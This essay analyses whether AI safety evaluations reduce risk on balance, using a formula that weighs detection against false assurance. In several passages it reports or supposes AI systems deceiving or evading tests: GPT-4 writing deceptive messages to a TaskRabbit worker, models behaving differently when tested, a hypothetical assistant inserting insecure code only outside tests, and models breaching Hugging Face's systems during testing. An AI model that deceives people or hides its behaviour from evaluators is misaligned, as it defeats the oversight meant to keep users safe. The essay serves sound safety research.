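# Do AI safety evaluations reduce risk on balance? Weighing false assurance against detection

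## How testing an AI system could leave people less safe

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or tends to do, to help people judge how dangerous it is. Developers of the most capable systems test new models before release, and outside organisations and government institutes run further tests. A developer that finds a danger early can act on it before it reaches the public. But tests miss some dangers, and a developer that finds nothing may drop precautions it would otherwise have kept. Whether evaluations make people safer on balance depends on which effect is larger.

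### What evaluations are and who runs them

General-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn their abilities from very large amounts of data instead of having them programmed in, so developers do not know in advance everything a new model can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides tests for the risk of large-scale harm into two groups. Dangerous capability evaluations measure whether a model could do great damage, such as by breaking into computer networks, helping someone acquire a weapon or copying itself onto other machines. Alignment evaluations measure whether the model would tend to use such abilities harmfully.

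Some evaluations are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic score. In others, called red-teaming, people try by hand to coax a model into dangerous behaviour. Shevlane and colleagues describe a Google DeepMind game, "Make-me-say", that measures skill at manipulation by having a model try to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. They also report that a group at the Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 and an early Claude could spread on their own before either model was widely released. As part of that work, the group had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

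Much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In-house testers know how the model works and have the fullest access to it, but they also work for the firm that wants to sell it, which is one reason to bring in outsiders such as METR and Apollo Research. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version of it and access to its raw written reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Companies grant this access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", as Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, put it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The terms may be improving,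 as OpenAI has since promised four outside groups "deep access", including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The British and American governments also test AI systems, through the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) respectively. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public has never seen, and developers often provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An executive order of June 2026 added a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to the most capable models before their first release to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists'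 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Participation is voluntary. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary. It commits them to independent outside evaluators but carries no penalties, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out.

Shevlane and colleagues want developers to respond to worrying evaluation results during training by delaying or pausing the run, or by switching to a different method or a weaker model. Before release, a developer can respond to such results by holding the model back, restricting who may use it, or strengthening its safeguards and its security against theft. Regulators can also use the results, and a few jurisdictions have begun to write risk management practices of this kind into law.

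Tests have made some companies more careful. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A member of OpenAI's safety committee has said that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports the remark but notes that details of when and why are lacking, so it is unclear whether test results were the reason.

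### What a pass leaves open

People can conclude more from a test result that shows danger than from one that shows none. If a model breaks into a test network, the testers know that it can break into networks of that sort. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the request badly, given it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. Some recent models can also tell a test from real use and may behave differently in each.

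Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a successful attempt sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but no number of failed attempts sets an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to check that testers have drawn out all of a model's ability. Their main example comes from computer security. In the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes past the memory reserved for it. Project Naptime later tested the same model with new scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. Anyone who took the first score as the measure of the model's ability would have underestimated it by a factor of at least fourteen.

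A test that fails to find a harmful capability does not prove that the model lacks it, and this is as true of newer models as it was of GPT-4 Turbo. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Textbooks make the same point when they distinguish absence of evidence from evidence of absence, as in CeSIA's *Limitations*.

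A pass can still provide some assurance. When the danger is human misuse, testers only need to be better at drawing out a model's abilities than the people who would misuse it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, for example when testers can retrain the model for the dangerous task and attackers cannot, but they think current evaluations fall short of that standard. Meeting it would not be enough for a system that might act harmfully on its own, since the system could use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out.

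A test result that suggests danger also needs interpreting. Success on a laboratory task shows that the system has an ability under laboratory conditions, but someone still has to judge how much harm that ability could do outside the laboratory.

### One system, two routes

Suppose a company has trained a hypothetical model, Heron, that can find and exploit flaws in hospital software when given the right tools. Nobody at the company knows this, but the company is wary of any new model, so it has already planned precautions before testing begins. For the first three months, only customers with verified identities will have access, and a small team will monitor their use for signs of attacks.

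On the first route, the testers connect Heron to good debugging tools and let it work for a week, and it takes over a replica of a hospital network. The company keeps both of its precautions and adds more. It trains Heron to refuse requests to attack networks, installs a filter to block the ones that get through, and gives hospital security staff a head start to repair the flaws. Some harm may still follow, though less than if nobody had run the test.

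In the second scenario, the testers have four days and use a simpler set-up. Heron fails every task, and their report accurately states that they found no serious hacking ability. A competitor is about to launch, and someone at the company asks why a model that cannot hack needs identity checks and a monitoring team. The company opens Heron to everyone on the first day and reassigns the monitoring staff. Some months later, a criminal group discovers the set-up that the testers never tried.

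Nobody on the second route lied or skipped a test. Yet the hospitals are worse off than if the company had never tested Heron, because both precautions would then have stayed in place.

Whether the test made people less safe depends on what the company had planned and how it responded to the result. If it had kept its precautions after the pass, the failed test would have wasted time and money but made no one less safe. The same would be true if it had never planned any precautions. On the first route, the company would have gained nothing by testing if it had launched Heron unchanged despite the alarm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this last point in general terms: a capability may go undetected, people may misunderstand its significance, or other priorities may override an accurate result.

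### False assurance

The second route is a case of false assurance, in which people become less cautious after a dangerous system passes an evaluation. This can happen even when no one has reasoned badly, because the definition depends on whether the system is dangerous and how people act after it passes. If Heron had been harmless, the same result and relaxed launch would have been justified reassurance, since the dropped precautions would have been unnecessary. Tests are partly meant to spare people such precautions.

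When a system passes a safety test, its developer can't tell whether relaxing is justified or is false assurance. In a hypothetical example, 20 of every 100 new systems are dangerous, and a test catches half of the dangerous ones and never flags a harmless one. Then 90 systems pass, of which 10 are dangerous. If developers relax after every pass, they are right to in 80 cases and falsely assured in 10. One developer may know these odds and relax anyway. Another may believe that the test catches nine in ten dangerous systems, and so expect only two dangerous systems to pass, when ten do. This is credulity, the belief that a test detects danger more reliably than it does. It is one cause of relaxation, and probably the easiest to correct.

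Deliberate misrepresentation is a different problem from false assurance, which can arise even when everyone involved is honest. A company might advertise tests as strong when it knows they are weak, or train a model to do well on the tests without making it any safer, which Shevlane and colleagues compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The public may lower its guard in either case, but the remedy for misrepresentation is audits and penalties for deceit. Many real cases may fall between the two. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. Leaving out that explanation can mislead readers whether or not anyone intended it to.

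Testing can also add risk in ways unrelated to false assurance. Shevlane and colleagues note that published results and methods may help people with bad intentions, that news of a rival's progress may tempt a company to rush, and that the test itself may do damage. The last of these happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during safety testing, as Axios reported. Weighing only detection against false assurance leaves out these harms, which makes testing look slightly better than it is.

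### Four quantities

Four quantities determine which of Heron's two routes matters more across all the dangerous systems that companies might build. Three of them are shares, either of expected harm (the size of each possible harm weighted by its probability) or of the precautions that would reduce that harm.

Detection power is the probability that an evaluation raises an alarm when the system is dangerous. It determines how often the first route happens, and in Heron's case it depended on the tools and time the testers had.

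Counterfactual caution is the share of a dangerous system's expected harm that precautions would avert if nobody evaluated the system. For Heron, it is the share that the identity checks and the monitoring team would have averted without an evaluation. Nobody observes this share directly once a test has taken place.

Relaxation is the share of that caution which people give up after a pass. If Heron's two precautions would together have averted 40% of the expected harm, and the looser launch still averts 10%, then the company has given up three quarters of its caution. (Both percentages are again invented.)

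The remaining harm is the harm that the original precautions would have let through. The response is the share of that harm that people avert by acting on an alarm. It is high if the company fixes or withholds the model, and zero if the company launches the model as planned.

Testing is more likely to make people safer when it is good at detecting dangers and people respond strongly to what it finds. It is less likely to do so when people would have been very cautious without the test and relax a lot after a system passes. A simple formula can weigh these effects against each other.

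### An old worry without a number

People who favour evaluations have warned about false assurance since at least 2023. Shevlane and colleagues, who argue at length for more testing, list "overtrust in evaluations" as a limitation and warn of "risky models being deployed under a false sense of security". They give the problem one sentence and do not estimate its size. Participants in an informal discussion on AI safety forums argued that if an outside body certifies a system, people may deploy it with fewer safety measures than they would demand for an uncertified one, which could reduce safety overall. This is risk compensation, in which people take more risk because something has become safer or because they believe it has. One reply in the same discussion was that most people in the field, including those who build the tests, knew that the tests were weak. On that view, false assurance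 would become a problem when the reputation of evaluations grew faster than their quality.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that evaluations are harmful on balance, mainly because they shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. One commenter there adds that telling people who do not know the field well that a given model cannot yet cause a given catastrophe may leave them less afraid than they should be. Another replies that evaluators' work has often helped to get AI laws passed, which would count in favor of evaluations.

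None of these arguments about the direction of effects comes with a measurement. *Notes on risk compensation*, the closest to a formal treatment, explains how safety measures can lead people to take more risk, but it explicitly does not aim to show that this happens in any particular domain. Forum writers have given rough odds for some of the ways evaluations might fail, and they present these as guesses. There appears to be no published estimate of the net effect for AI, meaning expected harm without evaluation minus expected harm with it.

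## When missed dangers outweigh detected ones

The short formula below shows how the four quantities combine and when their combined effect turns from good to bad. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use small mathematical models of testing in a similar way in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. They present the models as basic illustrations, not accurate descriptions of reality, and argue that writing out assumptions makes the unrealistic ones easier to notice. The formula here is also an illustration, and all its values for AI are invented.

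### Building the formula

Suppose a dangerous system would do 100 units of harm if nobody took any precautions. Without an evaluation, the developer's ordinary precautions would avert 30 of those units, leaving 70.

If the developer adds a test that catches half of all dangerous systems, a dangerous system is equally likely to trigger an alarm or pass. After an alarm, the developer keeps its ordinary precautions and also acts on the warning, which averts 60% of the remaining 70 units, so 28 get through. After a pass, the developer relaxes its precautions by 30%, so they avert 21 units instead of 30, and 79 get through. Expected harm is therefore 53.5 units, 16.5 fewer than without the test.

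The same steps work for any values. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous and *H* the harm that a dangerous system would do if nobody took precautions. Write *d* for detection power, *a* for the response to an alarm, *k* for relaxation after a pass and *c* for counterfactual caution. Then:

- without an evaluation, expected harm is *pH*(1 − *c*);
- after an alarm, a dangerous system does harm *H*(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*);
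- after a pass, it does harm *H*(1 − *c* + *kc*).

An alarm has probability *d* when the system is dangerous, and a pass has probability 1 − *d*. Weighting the two outcomes by these probabilities, multiplying by *p* and subtracting the total from the harm without an evaluation gives

**net effect = *pH* [ *d·a*·(1 − *c*) − (1 − *d*)·*k·c* ]**

The first term in the brackets is the gain from detection. There is a gain only if the test raises an alarm, ordinary precautions would have left some harm to avert, and people avert it. The second term is the loss from false assurance. There is a loss only if the test misses a danger and people who would otherwise have been cautious decide to relax. Both terms include counterfactual caution, which is how careful people would have been without the test. The more careful they would have been, the less additional harm they can avert after an alarm and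 the more caution they can lose after a pass.

Both *p* and *H* multiply the whole expression in brackets, so they change the size of the net effect but not its sign. If dangerous systems were twice as common, or twice as harmful, the net benefit or harm of testing would double. People who disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe can therefore still agree on whether testing makes one less likely.

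They may disagree about the other quantities instead. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* suggests that no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to block, postpone or restrict a model, which points to a low *a*. It also argues that evaluations have drawn effort away from rules that would make companies prove their research safe before continuing. If those rules would otherwise exist, *c* is high. One commenter replies that laws constraining AI companies will need working evaluators to enforce them, so building evaluation organisations now makes such laws easier to pass. On that view, caution would be lower without evaluations, and responses to alarms may become stronger later.

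### The break-even point

Evaluation reduces risk when the gain is larger than the loss. Rearranged, the condition is

**[ *d* / (1 − *d*) ] × [ *a* / *k* ] > *c* / (1 − *c*)**

The first bracket is the number of dangerous systems caught for each one missed. The second compares how strongly people respond to an alarm with how much they relax precautions after a pass. The right-hand side is the harm that ordinary precautions would prevent for each unit of harm they would let through.

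Solving for *d* gives the break-even detection power, the level above which testing makes people safer:

**break-even *d* = *kc* / [ *a*(1 − *c*) + *kc* ]**

The break-even point is zero if nobody relaxes after a pass, so even a weak test helps as long as people act on its alarms. It is one if some people relax and nobody acts on alarms, so every imperfect test does harm. If people respond perfectly to alarms but drop every precaution after a pass, the break-even point is *c*, because the test has replaced the precautions and must avert at least as much harm as they did.

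Epidemiologists have found a similar condition for HIV prevention. Grant, Mukandavire and colleagues (2017), in *When are declines in condom use while using PrEP a concern?*, modelled female sex workers in Johannesburg taking PrEP, a drug that prevents infection. They calculated how far condom use could fall before the women faced more risk than they had without the drug. Condom use could fall to zero if the drug protected at least as well as condoms had. If it protected less well, women who had used condoms less often could cut back more. With a drug 35% effective, women who had used condoms 90% of the time could cut back by 17%, but those who had used them 30% of the time could stop altogether. The parallel with testing is not exact, since the drug partly protects every woman who takes it, while a test gives no protection against a danger it misses.

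The harm from relaxing precautions also depends on who relaxes. *Individual HIV Risk versus Population Impact of Risk Compensation* simulated the same drug among men who have sex with men in the United States. It estimated that, with no change in behaviour, the drug would avert 33.3% of expected infections over ten years. The figure was 34–35% when only men who took the drug fairly reliably relaxed their other precautions, even if they relaxed completely. When men who took it poorly relaxed too, infections rose above the level with no relaxation once compensation reached 60%. Relaxing precautions after an AI evaluation likewise does harm where protection is missing, which is when a dangerous system has passed.

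A test that detects nothing can only increase risk or leave it unchanged. James McCormick sold more than 7,000 fake bomb detectors, modelled on a novelty golf ball finder, to Iraq and other countries, according to the BBC's *Fake bomb detector seller James McCormick jailed*. Soldiers, police and hotel guards trusted them, and truck bombs bound for two ministries in Baghdad passed through checkpoints that used them. With *d* at zero, the net effect is −*pHkc*, so the damage depends on how much other checking the guards would have done and how much of it they gave up. McCormick's lawyer disputed the damage on similar grounds, saying that guards had other devices at the checkpoints and that nobody had proved his client's had caused deaths. The judge nevertheless found that the fraud had contributed to death and injury.

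### A favourable case and an unfavourable one

The favourable case below uses the values from the 100-unit example. In the unfavourable case, the test is weaker, people respond less to alarms and relax more after a pass, and they would have been more cautious without a test.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Detection power (*d*) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Response (*a*) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Relaxation (*k*) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
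| Counterfactual caution (*c*) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Expected harm without evaluation | 0.70*pH* | 0.40*pH* |
| Expected harm with evaluation | 0.535*pH* | 0.70*pH* |
| Net effect | +0.165*pH* | −0.30*pH* |
| Break-even detection power | about 0.18 | 0.80 |

In the favourable case, testing removes almost a quarter of the expected harm, and it would still help if people responded to the results much less well. If they dropped every precaution after a pass, testing would still have a net benefit of 0.06*pH*. If they relaxed only as much as before but responded less to alarms, testing would help as long as their response removed more than about 13% of the remaining harm, down from 60%.

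In the unfavourable case, testing raises expected harm by three quarters. A stronger response to alarms would not reverse this, because even if people averted all the remaining harm after every alarm, the gain would be 0.12*pH* and the loss 0.336*pH*. With the response unchanged, testing would reduce harm only if the test caught more than 80% of dangerous systems or people gave up less than about 9% of their caution after a pass. Neither the favourable nor the unfavourable case is an estimate, and a reasonable range for each quantity might include the values used in both.

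Covid-19 testing gives some evidence of how much relaxation matters in practice. In late 2020, Liverpool offered rapid tests to everyone in the city who had no symptoms. Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2021), in *Sense and sensitivity*, report that the tests caught only 48.89% of infections, about the same share as in the favourable case. The British government advised at the time that "an unreliable test is worse than no test". Yet Zhang, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community asymptomatic rapid antigen testing on covid-19 related hospital admissions*, estimated that the programme reduced Covid-19 hospital admissions by 43% in its first four weeks and by 25% over the full two months, compared with similar neighbourhoods elsewhere in England.

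Those first four weeks fell almost entirely within a national lockdown, when a negative result gave people little extra freedom. That may be one reason the early effect was larger, but the city also ran fewer testing sites later. The programme's publicity campaign may also have made people more careful, whether or not they took a test. By contrast, *Is large-scale rapid CoV-2 testing a substitute for lockdowns?* found that a scheme combining rapid tests with reopening increased case rates, and considered whether people took more risks because a negative test made them feel too secure.

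Pugh and colleagues would use positive results to impose further restrictions but would not use negative results to lift existing ones. This keeps *k* near zero in the formula, so a weak test can still help. For Heron, it would mean keeping the identity checks and the monitoring team even if the tests found nothing.

### Having tests and improving them

Tests can do harm on balance even while research to improve them does good. Suppose research raises detection power by one percentage point. The test now catches one more dangerous system in every hundred. Each extra catch brings a response worth *a*(1 − *c*) and prevents a relaxation that would have cost *kc*, both as shares of *H*. But the same research may lead people to trust tests more, so that relaxation rises by *e* points. For small changes, the research does harm only if

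***e* > [ *a*(1 − *c*) + *kc* ] / [ (1 − *d*)*c* ]**

In the favourable case, a better test reduces harm unless relaxation rises by more than 3.4 points for each point of detection power. In the unfavourable case, where people would be safer with no tests, the threshold is about 1.4 points. Someone who would prefer to have no evaluations could therefore still support research to improve existing ones.

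Large improvements in detection are safer than small ones in this respect, because people cannot relax their precautions by more than 100%. In the unfavourable case, raising detection power by more than about 12 points would reduce harm even if people then dropped every precaution after a pass, though they would still be worse off than with no test. In the favourable case, the threshold is about 15 points. A series of small improvements, each highly publicised, is more worrying, at least until people have dropped nearly all their precautions.

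How much developers relax their precautions may have little to do with how much the test has improved. A review by Hedlund, as summarised in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), found that risk compensation occurs in some settings but not others, depending on how visible a safety measure is, how effective people think it is, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour and how much control they have over the situation. The review covered mostly personal health and injury, so its findings may not carry over to companies. But an AI developer about to launch a product has an obvious motive to relax its precautions and plenty of control over them.

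Developers can also raise trust without improving detection. *Improving the safety of AI evals*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, warns that companies selling AI may prefer quick, lax evaluations that reassure customers. If such an evaluation doesn't help detect dangers, people who take fewer precautions because of it are less safe. Faster results can have a similar effect. *Ending the Pandemic* argues that covid patients probably isolated more strictly while waiting for a result than after a negative one, so rapid tests could have increased transmission by ending the wait sooner.

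Research that exposes a test's weaknesses works in the opposite direction, because it lowers *k*. In the unfavourable case, reducing relaxation by ten points does as much good as raising detection power by seven points. In the favourable case, the same reduction is worth only about three points of detection power, since people have less caution to lose and the test misses fewer dangers. The retest of GPT-4 Turbo with better tools is an example of such research, since it gives developers a reason to distrust a low score. Barnett and Thiergart say that protective measures must therefore guard against more than the abilities a test has demonstrated.

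A test that often misses danger may still be right when it finds some, so such research need not make people doubt alarms as well as passes. If it did, the research could backfire. In Liverpool, 91.67% of positive results were correct, and Pugh and colleagues suggest telling people that a positive result is definite and a negative one inconclusive. They also admit that this message is hard to convey and could make people less willing to take the test.

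### Where the formula is too simple

The formula covers one decision about one system, but companies keep building new systems, and what they do after one test affects what they build next. *AI Safety* (2024) compares safety measures to chalk for a climber who is bound to fall eventually. Chalk lets the climber get higher and so fall further. Similarly, a safety measure might delay the first serious failure until AI systems are more powerful, which would increase *H*. In the favourable case, *H* would have to grow by about 31% to cancel the benefit of testing. The argument assumes that failure will come and that a later failure is certain to be worse. It is weaker if people use the extra time to prepare, or if they can avoid the failure.

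The formula also assumes only one kind of danger. Precautions such as identity checks protect against many dangers, while a test may cover only one. A system whose only danger is one that nobody tests for will always pass, and any relaxation of precautions that follows only adds expected harm. With the favourable values for relaxation and caution, the added harm is 0.09*pH*. If one untested danger is as likely and as harmful as the tested one, the combined net effect falls from +0.165*pH* to +0.075*pH*. With two such dangers, it becomes slightly negative. A developer can limit this harm by dropping only the precautions specific to the danger it has tested for.

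Testing can also do harm directly, as in the breach of Hugging Face. If each test carries a fixed expected harm, the formula must include another term for it, and *p* and *H* can then affect the sign of the net effect. When dangerous systems are rare or do little damage, even a small risk from the test itself may outweigh its benefits.

#### False alarms

The formula leaves out harmless systems. A false alarm may delay a developer and reduce its sales, but the formula assumes it makes nobody less safe. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains why that can be reasonable. Bodily defences such as pain and anxiety often respond when there is no danger, because an unnecessary response usually does little harm and a missed danger can be catastrophic.

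This reasoning depends on people still responding when the danger is real. Even an accurate test can produce many false alarms when danger is rare. Pugh and colleagues give the example of a test that correctly identifies 99% of infected people and 99% of uninfected people. If 1% of the population has the virus, half of all positive results are wrong. If AI developers took alarms less seriously after a run of false ones, *a* would fall. The value of *p* could then affect the sign, because a larger share of alarms are false when dangerous systems are rarer.

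Research on other warning systems gives mixed evidence. Engineers often set alarm thresholds low to miss as little as possible. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, the many resulting false alarms can make operators slower and less likely to respond. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* used American data from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with a higher share of false warnings. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12–29%. The effect was large enough that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to improve detection.

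*Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and reached a different conclusion. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the actual share in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, which may be why false alarms did not deter them from acting. The casualty figures measure harm more directly than surveys do, but areas with many false warnings may differ in other ways the analysis did not capture. It is therefore uncertain how much false alarms would reduce *a*, even for tornadoes.

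For AI, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that very conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. People may also discount accurate alarms. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts that when Anthropic warned in 2026 about the hacking abilities of its model Mythos Preview, some sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 had matched it on a range of tests without causing a catastrophe. Critics have also dismissed AI companies' broader warnings about self-improving systems as fear-mongering or marketing, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. Neither report measures whether this scepticism led anyone to take fewer precautions.

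In the favourable case, a lower alarm threshold that raised detection power by one point would do harm if it also cut the response by more than about 1.5 points. In the unfavourable case, it would do harm only if the response fell by more than five points, because the response has so little effect on the outcome.

#### Quantities that move together

Even detection power is hard to estimate separately from the other quantities in the formula, because tests can overlap. Suppose a developer runs 11 tests, each with a 30% chance of catching a dangerous system. If the tests were independent, at least one would raise an alarm 98% of the time. If they overlapped so much that they amounted to only three independent tests, the figure would be 66%. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined 11 tests in a Google DeepMind argument that a model could not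 secretly work against its developers. Nine of them measured the same ability, noticing that a task could not be finished without changing a configuration file.

Detection power also depends on whether the system behaves differently when tested. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning it would deliberately write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant did this on a random 1% of tasks, 1,000 tests would almost certainly expose it, and after a clean result the odds of misalignment would be below 1 in 20,000. But if the assistant could tell tests from real use, it could write secure code in all 1,000 tests and insecure code afterwards, and the same tests would then have a detection power of zero.

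The systems a test misses may also be more dangerous than the ones it catches, but the formula gives both the same *H*. In Liverpool, the missed cases were probably less of a threat, because the rapid test caught 85.7% of infections among people with the highest viral loads, who may also have been the most infectious. AI evaluations could instead miss the more dangerous cases. *Improving the safety of AI evals* points out that they may stop misaligned systems that are honest and let deceptive ones through. In the favourable case, the missed systems would have to be nearly five times as harmful as the caught ones before testing did more harm than good.

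## How often evaluations detect a dangerous system

Testing reduced risk in the favourable case above if it caught more than about 18% of dangerous systems, but in the unfavourable case it had to catch more than 80%. Nobody knows where real evaluations fall, because nobody has a list of dangerous AI systems to check the tests against. The most direct evidence comes from exercises in which researchers deliberately build a flawed system and see whether auditors can find the flaw. How well tests detect danger also differs between misuse and misalignment, since a misaligned system may hide the tendency the tests look for.

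### Noticing that a system has crossed a line

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, arrange tests along a single scale of danger, from mild to severe. Each system has a true position on the scale, which the testers cannot see. The system cannot succeed at tests above that position and may succeed at tests below it, but testers can miss those abilities too. They estimate the danger from the most severe ability they have observed. The model assumes that tests never raise false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

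The sensitivity rate, *r*, describes how well the tests cover each part of the scale. Suppose a developer has drawn a line on the scale and will add safeguards once a system crosses it. The developer notices a crossing only if the system succeeds at some test above the line. Over a very short stretch of the scale, the chance of this is *r* times the length of the stretch. If *r* is constant, multiplying the chances of a miss over all the stretches between the line and the system's true position gives exp(−*r* × distance). It follows that

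**chance of noticing = 1 − exp(−*r* × distance past the line)**

With *r* at 1, the developer has a 39% chance of noticing a system half a unit past the line, 63% at one unit and 86% at two. Tests are therefore least likely to catch systems that have only just become dangerous, when a warning would leave the most time to prepare. In the net-effect formula, *d* is the average of these chances across dangerous systems. If dangerous systems were spread evenly between zero and two units past the line, tests with *r* at 1 would catch about 57% of them.

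The estimate of danger also lags behind the actual danger. If the sensitivity *r* is constant, the estimate eventually settles at an average of 1/*r* units too low, so halving *r* doubles the error. If danger rises by one unit per period, the developer learns of a threshold crossing about 1/*r* periods late on average, provided the tests extend far enough up the danger scale.

Even coverage matters a great deal. Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, with the line halfway up a ten-unit scale. When coverage is even, the weaker set misses the crossing altogether slightly less than 10% of the time. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 starting one unit past the line, perhaps because the evaluators ran out of money for harder tests, the weaker set misses the crossing 40% of the time and the stronger one about 10%. If the line itself is in the thinly covered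 part of the scale, both sets miss more than 80% of crossings.

Competition could produce such a gap. In one of the paper's simulations, developers invest heavily in tests early and then cut back as the rewards for speed grow. The early tests keep the estimates accurate until systems exceed the range they cover, and the error jumps just past the danger threshold. In that case, past accuracy would be a poor guide to the accuracy of the next estimate. Rerunning the old tests on a slightly stronger system would not help much, because only tests between the old level of danger and the new one add information.

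These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured *r*. Bova and colleagues found it hard to translate the published results of evaluations by Apollo Research and METR into a sensitivity rate. Evaluators combine several sets of tests, and real dangers are hard to rank on a single scale.

### How much a clean record proves

Some dangerous behaviours appear only occasionally, such as a coding assistant inserting a security flaw. If a system misbehaves in a share *q* of cases, the chance that *n* independent trials all come out clean is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *q* is roughly 3/*n*. After *n* clean trials, testers can therefore put an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the rate of misbehaviour, at 95% confidence. That bound is 1% after 300 clean trials and 0.1% after 3,000. A system that passed 3,000 trials could still misbehave a thousand times a day if it were used a million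 times a day.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Anthropic's audits show how hard both conditions are to meet. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. If a model behaved well in 2,100 independent conversations, the bound would be 0.14%. If conversations with the same starting instruction always turned out alike, there would be only 700 independent trials and the bound would be 0.43%. In either case, the bound would apply to a mix of situations that the auditors chose to provoke bad behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues therefore treat the absolute scores as meaningless and use them only to compare models.

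A clean result on a test of abilities depends on other assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should make developers state and defend them. The evaluators must have thought of every important way the system could cause harm. The test tasks must be easier than the harmful tasks, or necessary steps towards them, so that a system that fails the test could not do the harmful tasks. And the evaluators must have drawn out the system's full ability. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these three assumptions held for 80% of dangerous systems, independently of the others. A test that caught a dangerous system whenever all three held, and only then, would catch about 51% of dangerous systems.

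Barnett and Thiergart think developers could sometimes justify these assumptions for misuse, more easily when the attackers are amateurs than when they are a state. If attackers have a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, evaluators lose most of their advantage. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify the assumptions for a system acting on its own, because it might find a route to harm that no human considered and that does not require success at the test tasks.

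### Why more tests may not mean more detection

Three tests that each catch half of all dangerous systems would together catch 87.5% if their misses were independent, but only 50% if they all missed the same systems.

A blind spot shared by every test limits the proportion of dangerous systems that testing can detect. If 40% of dangerous systems are undetectable by any available test, a test that catches half of all dangerous systems must catch five in six of the detectable ones. Three such tests, independent apart from the blind spot, would together catch 59.7% of dangerous systems, and adding more tests of the same kind could not raise this above 60%. Such a blind spot could be a danger that nobody has thought of or a shared mistake about how to give a model its tools.

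A developer who wants to raise *d* would therefore gain more from adding a test that misses different cases than from slightly improving one it already has. The number of tests in a safety report is weak evidence about *d* unless the developer also shows how much the tests' misses overlap.

### Evidence on misuse

The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with hands-on biology found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. They gave 76 of them access to the internet alone, and the other 77 access to the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with no safety classifiers to block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that together modelled the steps of producing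 a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. People with AI did better in four of the five individual tasks and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

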